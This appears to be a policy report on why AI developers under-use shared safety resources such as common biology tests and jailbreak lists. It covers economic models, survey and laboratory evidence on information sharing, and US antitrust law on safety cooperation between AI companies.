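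Suppose a shared set of tests checks whether AI models give dangerous help with biology. A developer expects that fixing the problems these tests find would be worth £900,000 a year. Its own tests already find £600,000 worth, so the shared tests add £300,000. Integrating them costs £100,000 in the first year. Running them requires giving their operator access to an unreleased model. This carries a 2% yearly chance of a leak that would cost £5 million, an expected loss of £100,000 a year. The £300,000 benefit exceeds the £200,000 total cost, so the developer uses the shared tests.

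If the developer's own tests improve until they find £750,000 worth of problems, the shared set adds only £150,000 and no longer covers its first-year cost. The developer then stops using the shared set, even though it is as good as before.

How far ahead a company looks also matters, because it pays the integration cost only once. Over three years, the developer with the better tests would gain £450,000 and pay £400,000, so it should use the pool after all. However, it would lose money if new AI models made the tests obsolete after a year. A short outlook may be reasonable in a field that changes this quickly.

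A developer that stays out is underusing the resource if its results would save the other members more than £50,000 in the first year, the amount by which joining would cost it more than it gains. The threshold may be lower, because part of what a company loses when a trade secret leaks is a gain to its competitors. Companies may therefore avoid exposure more than is best for the group.

### Network effects

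A pool has network effects when each user makes it more valuable to the others. For example, ten developers might be considering a common format for safety test results. Eight of them would each gain 1 for every other developer that adopts it, and lose 4.5 by switching. Of the other two, one will adopt the format whatever the others do and one never will.

If only the enthusiast uses the format, each of the eight would gain 1 and lose 4.5 by switching, so they all stay out. If all eight have switched, each gains 8 and loses 4.5, so none has a reason to leave. Both situations are stable, the first with one user and the second with nine. The tipping point is five users, after which every remaining developer except the sceptic gains by joining.

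Two equally good formats could therefore end up with one having one user and the other nine, depending on how they started. A temporary push, such as a government tester accepting results only in the new format, could produce a lasting change. Unlike in the contribution game, the developers' interests don't conflict here, so agreeing to switch on the same day could be enough, without any need for punishment.

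Departing from an established standard puts an organisation at a disadvantage. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives the example of a manufacturer that departs from the standard USB connector and makes a product that doesn't fit most devices. The effect is weaker for shared safety software because users can adapt it freely, as they have with Petri, but compatibility with partners was one reason Apollo Research moved to Inspect.

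### Absorptive capacity

Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) that a company needs related knowledge of its own to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. On this view, in-house research produces new discoveries and also trains staff to understand discoveries made elsewhere. A company that cuts its own research to rely on shared resources may therefore lose the ability to use them.

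In-house knowledge raises both *V* and *A* in the take-up condition, because a company with more expertise gets more out of a shared resource but also has a better alternative. The table applies this to the biology tests, assuming a cost of £200,000 for every company.

| Developer | Value of the shared tests | Value of its own tests | Gain from sharing | Uses the pool? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety team | £100,000 | £0 | £100,000 | No |
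| Small team | £600,000 | £200,000 | £400,000 | Yes |
| Large team | £900,000 | £750,000 | £150,000 | No |

Here only the middle developer uses the tests, because the first can't interpret the results and the third hardly needs them. More publicity or a lower price wouldn't help the first developer much, because it lacks the staff to act on what it finds. It would benefit more from training, or from an outside evaluator that ran the tests and explained the results.

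*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) observes that the expertise to develop and apply safety knowledge remains concentrated in certain institutions and regions. As a result, only some organisations can use a published method, even though it is free to everyone.

### Stigma as a signal

Exposure cost comes from what a company reveals while using a pool, whereas stigma comes from the fact that it used one at all. In a simple example, two of ten developers have a serious security weakness, and a pool offers emergency help worth 5 to each of those two. Investors can't see which developers are weak, but they can see which ones ask for help. A developer that investors know to be weak loses 8 in market value, and one that they only suspect loses 8 multiplied by the probability that it is weak.

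As long as no developer asks for help, investors give each one a 20% chance of being weak, and each loses 1.6. A weak developer that asks for help reveals its weakness and loses 8. Asking adds 6.4 to its loss and brings help worth 5, so it stays silent. Both weak developers make the same choice, and the help goes unused even though it is free and they need it.

A developer that investors already know to be sound could use the service without changing their opinion of it. The companies most willing to be seen using it may therefore be those that need it least. The pool could remove this problem by hiding who asks, or by having all ten developers take part in regular exercises that outsiders could not tell apart from real requests. However, if requests were hidden, customers and investors would continue to trust a company with a serious weakness.

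The stigma model applies only when outsiders can see who uses a shared resource and take that use as a sign of trouble. Outsiders do not infer trouble when a developer downloads a popular testing tool, so stigma is a poor explanation for low use of open software.

### Five factors for cooperation

Askell and colleagues study cooperation on safety more broadly than the sharing of resources. They consider two companies that race to develop similar AI systems and would both prefer that neither cut corners on safety. A company "cooperates" if it keeps investing an acceptable amount in safety, even if it competes in everything else. It cooperates when it expects a better result from doing so, given how likely it thinks the other company is to cooperate.

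Suppose each company gets 6 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. A company that cooperates alone gets −2, and one that cuts corners while the other cooperates gets 5. If *p* is the chance that the other cooperates, cooperating is worth 6*p* − 2(1 − *p*) and cutting corners is worth 5*p*. Cooperating is better when *p* is above two-thirds.

The paper's five factors are the level of trust (*p*) and the four payoffs. With these figures, changing any one payoff by 1 lowers the trust required from two-thirds to one half. The examples in the table come from OpenAI's summary of the paper.

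| Factor | Change that helps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each company is surer that the other will cooperate | Companies disclose how much they invest in safety |
| Shared upside | Both gain more if both cooperate (6 becomes 7) | Fraud specialists from different companies meet to discuss methods |
| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs less (−2 becomes −1) | EU rules on lead-free solder, under which a manufacturer loses little if another ignores them |
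| Low advantage | Cutting corners alone gains less (5 becomes 4) | USB connectors |
| Shared downside | Both lose more if neither cooperates (0 becomes −1) | The Three Mile Island accident, after which US nuclear operators set up a body to inspect their plants |

"Exposure" here means the loss from cooperating when the other company doesn't, which is different from the exposure cost of revealing secrets.

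The factors also explain why trust alone isn't enough to make developers contribute in the contribution game. A developer that was certain the other four would contribute would still get 4 by holding back and only 2 by joining them. Trust helps only after something else, such as exclusion or the prospect of future rounds, has made contributing alongside the others more attractive than free-riding. One company's openness then gives the others reason to be open in return, so trust can build on itself, and distrust can spread in the same way.

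Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their model simplifies. Real companies cooperate to varying degrees and may neglect safety unintentionally. They also assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which may not be true of AI, and mostly treat companies as driven by profit alone, which they find implausible. They regard the result as a pessimistic case, so evidence that companies cooperate more than the model predicts would not be surprising.

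### AI safety as a global public good

A public good is open to everyone, and one person's use leaves no less for others. Blomquist and colleagues examine the argument that AI safety is a global public good, like a stable climate. If safer AI prevents a disaster, everyone benefits, including countries and companies that contributed nothing. The developer that paid for the work gets only a small part of the benefit, so markets are likely to provide too little. This is the contribution game in which the whole world benefits, and it is an argument for public funding.

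They also distinguish three ways in which efforts can add up, and each gives low participation a different meaning:

- With an *aggregate* good, every contribution adds to the total. A shared collection of incident reports is an example, and each missing contributor makes it somewhat worse.
- With a *best-shot* good, one success is enough for everyone. If a single laboratory invents a reliable way to verify an AI system, it doesn't matter that nobody else contributed, as long as the others adopt it.
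- With a *weakest-link* good, the least careful participant sets the level of safety. Ninety per cent take-up of a security measure may achieve little if the remaining developer leaks a dangerous model.

The argument has limits. Safety research itself uses computing power, funding and specialists that others then cannot use. Some safety work also makes AI more capable. Better methods for understanding a model's inner workings, for example, might help people supervise it but also help them build riskier applications. A government may refuse to share such work with a rival state even if sharing it would make everyone safer.

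Calling safety a global responsibility can also weaken the responsibility of the few companies and states that create most of the risk. If companies expect to have to give away their advances, they may invest less in making them. Blomquist and colleagues write mainly about states and propose research questions rather than policies, so their analysis doesn't show how strong these effects are among developers.

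Safety also differs from the tools that help produce it. Nobody can exclude a country from the benefits of preventing a disaster, but the Frontier Model Forum keeps its warnings from non-members. Its information exchange is a club good that may contribute to a public one. Theories of public goods explain why members might contribute too little to the exchange, but not why a member with full access wouldn't use what is there.

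### What each cause predicts

Several causes can produce the same low use, so it helps to know who uses a pool, what it contains and when use changes. Free-riding and the risk of exposure are especially easy to confuse, because both can leave a pool with many readers and few contributors. Adding to a list of jailbreaks, for example, exposes a company more than reading it does. Members concerned about exposure should willingly share harmless material and withhold sensitive material, whereas free-riders would withhold both whenever preparing them took work.

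Fear of lawsuits is one part of exposure cost, and its effect can be tested by comparing sharing before and after companies get a safe harbour, which is a legal rule or official guidance that protects defined conduct from liability. If this fear keeps companies from sharing, sharing should rise afterwards. The rise may be small, because a safe harbour changes the decision only of companies that would have shared if not for the legal risk. The last column of the table gives another explanation to rule out in each case.

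| Cause | Predicted pattern | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Free-riding | Many users, few contributors | A pool that one institution supplies by design, such as Inspect |
| Integration cost | Few users of a well-stocked pool; more when connecting becomes easier | Potential users haven't heard of the pool or have better tools |
| Exposure cost | Members share only harmless or already public material | The pool's rules forbid sensitive material |
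| Network effects | Nearly all or nearly none use it, with sudden shifts between the two | A new legal or customer requirement |
| Lack of absorptive capacity | Companies without specialists don't use even free resources | The resource doesn't address their needs |
| Stigma | Those most in need stay away, especially when others can see who uses the pool | Those most in need lack the staff to use it |
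| Legal fear | Sharing rises after a safe harbour | Publicity or new funding that arrives at the same time |

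## What surveys and experiments show about sharing and take-up

Researchers have tested explanations for low use by asking people in surveys and interviews why they share or hold back. They have also run experiments, changing one condition, such as whether participants can fine each other, and measuring what participants do. People may misjudge their own motives or prefer not to admit them when asked, and the experiments test only the conditions the researchers chose.

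### Members of a Swiss sharing centre

Switzerland's national centre for information on cyberattacks runs a closed group for senior managers who protect critical infrastructure. Members post warnings on an internal message board, comment on them, and meet in person if they want to know more. Sharing is voluntary. *To share or not to share* (Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues, 2019) surveyed all 424 members in late 2017, and 262 (62%) replied.

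The questionnaire measured contribution in two ways. Members rated their agreement that they frequently shared their own knowledge, documents and experience, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 2.68, slightly below neutral. They also estimated how often they commented on other people's warnings, on a seven-step scale from "never" to "every time". The average was 2.34, between "rarely" (less than 10% of the chances they had) and "occasionally" (about 30%).

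Other questions covered beliefs that might explain why some members shared more than others. The last two columns of the table show how members who held each belief more strongly differed from the rest, after allowing for their other answers, age, education, industry and years of membership.

| Belief | Average (1 to 5) | Commenting on warnings | Sharing their own information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing is useful | 4.10 | More | No clear difference |
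| Others will help me in return | 3.88 | More | More |
| Colleagues' information is reliable and useful | 3.82 | No clear difference | More |
| Sharing improves my standing in the group | 3.46 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Sharing takes too much time and effort | 3.14 | Less | Less |
| I expect pay, a bonus or job security in return | 2.16 | No clear difference | More |

Members strongly approved of sharing but shared little. Effort had the clearest link with behaviour, especially with commenting. A member who scored one point higher on the effort scale scored about 0.23 points lower on sharing, other things being equal. Members make contact by commenting before they meet, so those who find it laborious may drop out before the useful conversation begins.

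The result on reciprocity fits the repeated game described earlier. Reputation had no clear link with either measure. The group works in private and shares classified material, so a member can't gain public credit for helping. Mermoud and colleagues took their reputation questions from research on public forums and suspect the questions suited this group poorly.

These links don't establish causes. Someone who rarely shares may find it laborious because they lack practice. Members also reported their own behaviour, and the final analysis covered only the 188 members (44%) who had answered every relevant question. Managers who ignore the centre were probably less likely to fill in its questionnaire. Mermoud and colleagues call for controlled experiments to test causation.

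### Contents and software

What leads people to use a shared resource may differ from what leads them to contribute to it. Zibak, Sauerwein and Simpson (2021), in *A Success Model for Cyber Threat Intelligence Management Platforms*, surveyed 152 people who used software for collecting, checking and passing on information about cyberattacks. They invited users, mainly in the United Kingdom and the rest of Europe, through forums and mailing lists in autumn 2020, and encouraged them to pass the questionnaire on, so the survey has no response rate.

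Users rated the software higher than its contents. On a scale from 0 to 6, average scores ranged from 4.17 to 4.34 on the four questions about the software, and from 3.36 to 3.80 on the six questions about the quality of its contents, such as accuracy, relevance and timeliness.

Users who rated the platform's contents more highly also used it more. A user whose rating of the contents was one standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary) above average was about 0.23 standard deviations higher on use, other ratings being equal. Users who rated the contents more highly also tended to be more satisfied, and more satisfied users tended to use the platform more. Including this indirect link raises the figure for contents to about 0.33. The direct links between use and ratings of software quality (0.12) and the vendor's support (0.17) were not clearly different from zero.

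Users of Automated Indicator Sharing also complained about its contents. However, Zibak and colleagues surveyed only people who already used a platform, so they would have missed anyone kept away by poor software. The difference between 0.23 for contents and 0.17 for support is also too small to show that contents matter more than support.

### Reasons for staying out

ExecutiveBiz's *Intel Survey* reports that Intel's security business surveyed 500 security professionals in North America, Europe and Asia Pacific in 2015. FedScoop's *Industry eager to receive, hesitant to share cyber threat data* reports that 91% were interested in shared threat information, but only 42% took part in sharing it. More than a third were reluctant to give information even if they received some in return. ExecutiveBiz says the 42% had adopted shared information, which is take-up, whereas FedScoop says they were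 active in exchanges. Neither account shows how many both gave and received information.

The Paypers' *Only 42 percent of infosec pros use shared threat intelligence* reports why some respondents' companies had not adopted sharing. The percentages add up to more than 100, so respondents could evidently choose more than one reason.

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Company policy | 54% |
| Industry regulations | 24% |
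| Lack of information | 24% |
| Fear that others could trace the data to them or their organisation | 21% |

The top answer doesn't explain why a company forbids sharing. Its lawyers may fear a lawsuit, it may want to protect trade secrets, or nobody may have reviewed the rule for years. Each reason would need a different remedy. Intel also sold security products, so it had a commercial interest in the subject.

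Another vendor's survey, Pulsedive's *Sharing, Compared Part 3*, asked practitioners about their exchanges with peers. Legal liability and restrictions on sharing had each risen two places since the previous survey, to the top of the list of challenges. Respondents were still spending as many hours on these exchanges as before, although they may have become more careful about what they said.

Interviews can uncover reasons that a fixed list leaves out. *A Structured Analysis of Information Security Incidents in the Maritime Sector* (2021) draws on interviews at five companies. Two belonged to sharing groups and had learned useful things from them, and the other three thought joining could be useful. Reasons for staying out included distrust of the other participants and having no incidents to contribute. The second reason is almost the opposite of free-riding, because these companies could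 have benefited without contributing but stayed out. A rule that admits only contributors would give them more reason to do so.

A main reason companies kept incidents quiet was fear of damage to their image, yet two interviewees knew of unpublished incidents at other companies. Some sharing therefore happens that no register can count. One interviewee proposed anonymous reporting, and the interviews also suggested that small, informal groups that talk in person may learn more than large official ones. These ideas conflict somewhat, since a company can hardly stay anonymous in a small group that meets in person.

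### Researchers and developers of open models

Scientists also often cite effort as a reason for not sharing data. For *Data Sharing by Scientists* (2011), Carol Tenopir and colleagues surveyed 1,329 scientists, mostly in universities. The most common reasons for not making data available electronically were lack of time (54%) and lack of funding (40%). Only about 14% said that their data should not be available.

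Researchers' stated willingness to share data is a poor guide to whether they will share it when asked. In *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, Mirko Gabelica and colleagues (2022) requested data from 1,792 papers whose authors had declared themselves willing to share. They received it for only 122, or 6.8%.

There is less evidence from AI developers. In *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 projects that had released language models for others to download and adapt. The projects ranged from volunteer groups to large companies, and included Meta's Llama. The researchers found six of the interviewees through a list of the 250 most downloaded models that met their criteria. That list contained no community-driven projects, so they added the other 11 from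 projects they knew of. Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes, and two researchers checked how its contents were classified.

Linåker and colleagues list barriers without ranking them. The last column of the table, which is not from their work, matches the barriers with the causes modelled in the previous section.

| Area | Barriers that developers described | Closest cause |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Companies treat training methods as secrets; few outsiders have the expertise to help | Exposure cost; lack of absorptive capacity |
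| Data | Copyright; reluctance to give away datasets that cost a lot to make | Legal fear; free-riding |
| Software | Tools depend on a company's internal systems; competing tools divide contributors | Integration cost; network effects |
| Computing | Projects struggle to get enough for training | Scarcity of a rival resource |
| Evaluation | None listed | None |

Expertise was a particular problem in countries with few specialists. A developer at the Polish SpeakLeash Foundation said an internal team did most of the training because hardly anyone else in Poland had the necessary skills. Volunteers could help with other parts of such a project, but they would need more than its published code to train a model.

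Linåker and colleagues list no barriers to collaborating on evaluation, which is encouraging for shared safety tests. They list eight ways in which developers already work together on it, including common testing software and public rankings. This fits the wide use of Inspect. But most of these evaluations compare how well models perform, and publishing them helps developers advertise good models. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon is harder to share. The projects studied had also all chosen to release their models, so their developers probably favour openness more than the staff of most frontier companies do.

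No published survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked staff at the frontier companies why they use or ignore shared safety resources. The closest is an interview with the developers of Llama, which covered building models rather than making them safe. Even a short anonymous questionnaire to the safety teams of the Frontier Model Forum's six members would add a good deal. It could ask which shared tests they ran in the past year, which they considered and rejected, and who decided.

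### Experiments on contributing

Researchers can give everyone in a laboratory experiment the same incentives and then change one rule. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had students in Zurich play a version of the contribution game in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000). Each of four players received 20 tokens per round and could keep them or put them into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each player, so it was worth 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the person who gave it.

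Each player earned 32 if all four gave everything and 20 if nobody gave. If one player kept everything while the other three gave everything, that player earned 44 and the others earned 24 each. Players played ten rounds under these rules and ten in which they could see what each of the others had given and then pay to reduce one another's earnings. A purely selfish player would never pay to punish anyone in the last round, so the others should ignore the threat of punishment in that round and, by the same reasoning, in every earlier one.

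| Groups | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| New partners every round | About 19% of tokens | About 58% |
| The same four players throughout | About 38% | About 85% |

Players paid to punish each other, and contributions rose steeply. Without punishment, contributions fell over time, and by the final round about half the members gave nothing even in groups that kept the same members throughout. Keeping the same partners still doubled contributions without any fines, which supports the argument that repetition helps. But fines cost both the punisher and the punished money, so higher contributions do not necessarily leave a group better off.

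The result depends on punished players being unable to retaliate. In *Punishment and Counter-Punishment in Public Good Games*, Nikos Nikiforakis (2008) let them do so. Cooperators became less willing to punish, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups without punishment.

Many shared resources are useful only above a certain size. A library of test results, for example, is useful only if it covers most developers. Robyn Dawes and colleagues (1986), in *Organizing Groups for Collective Action*, studied this situation in groups of seven. Each person had $5 to keep or give. If at least three people gave, or five in some sessions, all seven received a $10 bonus.

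Somebody might withhold the $5 for fear of losing it if too few others give, or in the hope of keeping it and collecting the bonus as well, for a total of $15. The experimenters removed one of these reasons at a time. A refund returned the $5 to contributors if the group missed its target. A levy took the $5 from non-contributors if the group succeeded, so that everyone finished with $10.

| Rule | People who gave, first experiment | People who gave, second experiment |
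|---|---|---|
| Neither refund nor levy | 51% | 64% |
| Refund if the group fails | 61% | 65% |
| Levy on non-contributors if it succeeds | 86% | 93% |

The levy made a large difference, but the refund made little. The refund removed the fear of wasted effort but not the temptation to free-ride, and players may have expected others to free-ride. Refunds worked better when people could give any amount they liked. Charles Cadsby and Elizabeth Maynes (1999), in *Voluntary Provision of Threshold Public Goods with Continuous Contributions*, found that a money-back guarantee helped such groups reach their target, particularly when the target was high.

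A refund is easy to arrange for money but not for a jailbreak, because other members can't forget one they have read. A pool could get a similar effect by keeping submissions sealed until enough members had sent theirs. The levy is harder to copy, because a forum of competitors would have to establish what a member had withheld before charging for it.

### Experiments on stigma and rewards

Stigma is hard to study in real organisations because those that avoid a service seldom say why. Olivier Armantier and Charles Holt recreated it in a laboratory in *Can Discount Window Stigma Be Cured?* The discount window is the Federal Reserve's facility for emergency loans to banks. They found that once participants had come to treat borrowing as a bad sign, the stigma was hard to remove, an effect of history that the earlier model of stigma left out. The first few uses of an emergency service may therefore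 affect its reputation more than later changes to its rules.

In *Did awarding badges increase data sharing in BMJ Open?* (2020), Anisa Rowhani-Farid, Adrian Aldcroft and Adrian Barnett tested whether a reward would increase data sharing among medical researchers. They randomly divided 160 papers into two equal groups. They offered the authors in one group a badge on the published paper if they shared their data, and wrote to the other group without offering one. Each group shared two datasets. These numbers are too small to rule out a large effect in either direction, but they give no sign that the badge worked.

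An earlier study, *Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices* (Mallory Kidwell and colleagues, 2016), had suggested that badges greatly increase data sharing. It reported that under 3% of articles in the journal *Psychological Science* had open data before the journal introduced badges, and 39% did by the first half of 2015. The study compared the journal before and after the change and with other journals, but it did not assign anyone at random. Psychologists were arguing intensely about unreliable results in those years, and authors who favoured openness may have sent more of their papers to a journal that rewarded it. Badges may also work better where researchers already respect data sharing and have somewhere to put the data.

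Neither the badge trial nor the Swiss survey found that hope of a better reputation led people to share. Both samples were fairly small, so there may still be an effect. But the two studies offer little support for a forum that plans to reward contributors with public recognition.

### Reported reasons and observed behaviour

Time and effort are among the main reasons scientists give for not sharing, and they had the clearest link with behaviour in the Swiss centre. None of the experiments tested this barrier, although it has the best support from surveys. Contributing in the laboratory games takes only a few seconds, and the badge trial offered a reward without reducing the work of preparing a dataset.

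Free-riding, by contrast, is common in the games, where players are anonymous, and it spreads over time. Hardly anyone in the surveys says they don't participate because others will do the work, but the questionnaires seldom offer that answer. We therefore can't infer from the surveys that free-riding is rare, or from the games that it explains most low contribution in practice. The maritime companies that felt they had nothing to offer would look like free-riders to anyone who only counted contributions.

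The surveys and experiments seem to conflict on compulsory sharing. Fines and levies raised contributions in the laboratory, but Mermoud and colleagues advise against compulsion because people under pressure may send information that is irrelevant, late or false. The conflict arises partly because participants in the experiments shared interchangeable tokens, whereas jailbreaks differ in importance. A company could meet a quota by sharing 50 trivial jailbreaks and withholding the one that matters. A penalty for sharing too few would probably increase the number shared, but not necessarily their usefulness.

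The evidence on reciprocity is consistent. Swiss managers who expected help in return shared more, and Zurich students gave about twice as much when they stayed with the same partners. This is the most relevant finding for the Frontier Model Forum because its six members deal with each other year after year. However, the students could see how much the others had given, whereas a company can find a flaw and not tell the other members.

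### From individuals to large rival companies

Most participants in the experiments were individuals who risked a few dollars or francs of their own. At a company, engineers, security staff, lawyers and executives may all have to approve a decision to share, and any of them may stop it. A researcher who is willing to send a warning may work under a policy that forbids it, as the 54% in the Intel survey suggests. Nudges aimed at individuals, such as badges, can't change that policy.

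Companies may also behave less generously than individuals. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut et al., 2003), a review of experiments, found that groups generally competed harder than single players facing the same payoffs. Rival developers can also retaliate in many ways, from withdrawing access to their products to hiring away staff, and this threat may discourage them from punishing one another, as it did the participants in Nikiforakis's experiment. But companies have more at stake than students in an experiment, because a competitor's accident could bring new restrictions on the whole industry.

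An experiment that assigned whole companies to different rules would include far too few companies to be informative. With six members, three in each group, one unusual company could produce the entire result. The Forum could randomise warnings instead. Suppose it passed on 200 warnings in a year and attached a ready-to-run test to 100 of them, chosen at random. Each warning would go to the five members that had not sent it, so members would have 500 chances to act on warnings with a test and 500 on warnings without one. If members tested their models against 30% of the warnings that came with a test and 10% of the others, the work needed to act on a warning would be a large part of the reason for low take-up. If the two rates were about equal, the Forum would have to look for another cause, such as how relevant the warnings were.

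## Whether competition law and liability deter sharing

AI developers have cited competition law as an obstacle to cooperating on safety since at least 2024, when Anthropic asked US regulators to explain what kinds of safety cooperation the law allows. US law gives companies considerable room to exchange warnings but very little to agree to slow down, and public debate in 2026 often failed to distinguish between the two.

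### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US competition (or antitrust) statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A company that decides alone to delay a product doesn't break it, because it has made no agreement. Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints, and they have two ways of deciding which restraints are unreasonable.

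Some agreements are illegal *per se*, meaning that courts condemn them without examining their effects. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output normally fall under this rule. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. If two bakeries agree to bake fewer loaves, they can't defend themselves by showing that bread stayed cheap. If they share a laboratory that tests flour for mould, a court would ask what the laboratory achieves and whether it weakens competition between them.

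Felstead applies these rules to cooperation between AI companies and concludes that courts would probably uphold most of it. The table extends his analysis to pooled computing, which he lists as a form of cooperation but doesn't examine separately.

| Act | Likely treatment | What would add risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a vulnerability | Rule of reason; probably lawful | Including release dates, prices or customer data |
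| Running a common test | Rule of reason; probably lawful | Letting a rival infer commercial plans from an unreleased model |
| Pooling computing for safety research | Rule of reason; probably lawful | Agreeing to limit the computing each company buys for itself |
| Agreeing to delay a release | Possibly illegal *per se* | The delay is itself the restriction |

The antitrust risk of pausing development depends largely on how companies arrange the pause. Felstead considers a scheme by Alaga and Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on it, and the other developers stop work on similar models. He finds little risk if each company pauses voluntarily under public pressure, and none if a law requires the pause. He finds a considerable risk that a contract to pause together would be treated as *per se* illegal.

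In another version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor and promises to pause whenever the auditor reports that anyone's model has failed. One company's failure would still halt another's output, so separate contracts don't remove the problem. But an independent auditor with fixed criteria would help the companies argue for the rule of reason. The Supreme Court applied that rule to college sport in 1984 because teams can't play each other without agreeing on some restrictions, though it still struck down the restriction in that case.

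Good intentions are a weak defence under competition law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers had agreed not to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. The law firm Holland & Knight therefore advises that a court would view an agreement to slow AI development collectively very differently from an agreement to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable.

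### The guidance and its withdrawal

The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce these rules. In 2000 they published guidelines on how they would judge collaboration between competitors. The guidelines included "safety zones", within which the agencies presumed a collaboration lawful without looking into its circumstances. One covered companies with a combined market share of no more than 20%, and another covered research projects with at least three independent rivals.

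Large AI developers would seldom have qualified. Two companies with 15% of a market each would have exceeded the limit, and a research project that included all six members of the Frontier Model Forum would have qualified only if there were three comparable efforts outside it. Developers could still use the guidelines to understand how the agencies reasoned.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. They said the guidelines did not reflect later court decisions and relied on outdated methods of analysis, according to Mondaq's *The FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Antitrust Guidance*. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now chairman of the FTC, voted against withdrawal. The agencies offered no replacement and told businesses to consult the statutes and court decisions.

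In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance. The Justice Department's announcement listed algorithmic pricing and data sharing as possible subjects but didn't mention AI safety. It asked for comments by 24 April. Winston & Strawn's *FTC And DOJ Request Public Comments* (2026) noted that the agencies hadn't said whether or when new guidelines would follow. They were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In September a senior official said the Justice Department was considering guidance specifically on AI safety. The agencies appear not to have issued a replacement by mid-November, when antitrust experts were still asking for one.

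Companies can meanwhile turn to several other texts and procedures, which differ in how far they protect against private lawsuits. This matters because private businesses and individuals bring most US antitrust cases, and a plaintiff who wins can collect three times the actual loss.

| Instrument | What it offers | Protection from private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 statement on cyber information | The agencies' view that properly designed sharing of technical threat data is unlikely to raise concerns | None directly, though courts may find it persuasive |
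| Business-review letter | The Justice Department's present intentions about one proposed project | None directly, though courts may find it persuasive |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The rule of reason for joint research; lower damages for companies that notify the agencies | Partial |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | An exemption for sharing cyber threat data | Yes, within its subject, while the Act is in force |

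The 2014 statement is the closest precedent for a shared list of jailbreaks. It covered technical material, such as attack signatures and methods of defence, rather than prices, output or business plans. A legal analysis that Mondaq published in October 2026 describes it as a useful model for sharing threats and vulnerabilities, but not for discussions of how fast to develop AI or when to release it.

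A company can ask the Justice Department for a business-review letter by describing its plan. The department can reply that it doesn't intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it won't say. A favourable reply doesn't bind the department. As of 2025 no frontier developer had asked for a letter, and Felstead suggests that they may fear a noncommittal answer, which would leave them more worried than before.

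Congress passed the first version of the research act in 1984 because companies feared that joint research would bring lawsuits. Under the current version, courts must apply the rule of reason to companies that carry out a joint venture under a contract. Joint ventures can include experiments, testing, exchanging research information and running shared facilities, so a written agreement to design a common test or operate a safety computing cluster would probably qualify. Companies that notify the agencies can limit their damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. The act doesn't cover agreements to restrict or divide sales, or exchanges of cost or price information that the research doesn't need.

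### Felstead's proposals

Felstead concedes that safety cooperation may rarely break the law, but argues for reform because uncertainty deters it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose sharing is worth $200,000 a year to a company, and carries a 3% yearly chance of a lawsuit that the company would win after spending $10 million on its defence. The expected cost is $300,000 a year, so the company doesn't share, even though it is certain that sharing is legal. If an exemption let courts dismiss such a case early, after the company had spent $2 million, the expected cost would fall to $60,000 and the company would share.

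He proposes four reforms, two of which need Congress:

- *An amended research act.* Congress would permit pauses in development that respond to a specific danger, through a process that is transparent, limited in time and open to review.
- *An exemption for sharing information on AI risks*, modelled on the 2015 cyber act. The Law Reform Institute has drafted one that covers information and assistance meant to prevent, investigate or reduce risks from frontier models. It would let the agencies ask a court to stop conduct that harmed competition.
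- *New guidelines on collaboration.* These would either create a safe harbour for AI safety research or state that the agencies will judge it under the rule of reason.
- *Business reviews at the government's invitation.* The Justice Department would encourage developers to apply, which should reduce their fear of starting an investigation by asking.

*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) adds that the 2015 act may already cover some exchanges between AI companies. The extension that the House of Representatives has passed would also add a definition of AI to the act, according to MeriTalk.

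The proposals for guidance are quicker to carry out but weaker, since a new administration can reverse the guidance and private plaintiffs can sue despite it. In the example above, a letter from the Justice Department would help only if it made plaintiffs less likely to sue or courts quicker to dismiss the case. An amended research act would be the most useful reform for pauses, but also the most dangerous if badly drafted, because it would permit competitors to hold back products together.

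### The dispute of 2026

In 2024 Anthropic asked for guidance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September 2026 in an essay calling on developers to slow the most advanced work until safety research could catch up. He wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, such as mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes this as a request to let competing laboratories discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Given the analysis above, Amodei had good reason to think such limits would be risky without a waiver.

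OpenAI disagreed that companies had to wait. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on 15 September that safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been under way for several weeks and needed no waiver. He compared the talks to safety cooperation between airlines. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that they seemed to concern cooperation on safety rather than a general slowdown. If so, both companies could be right, because they were describing different activities.

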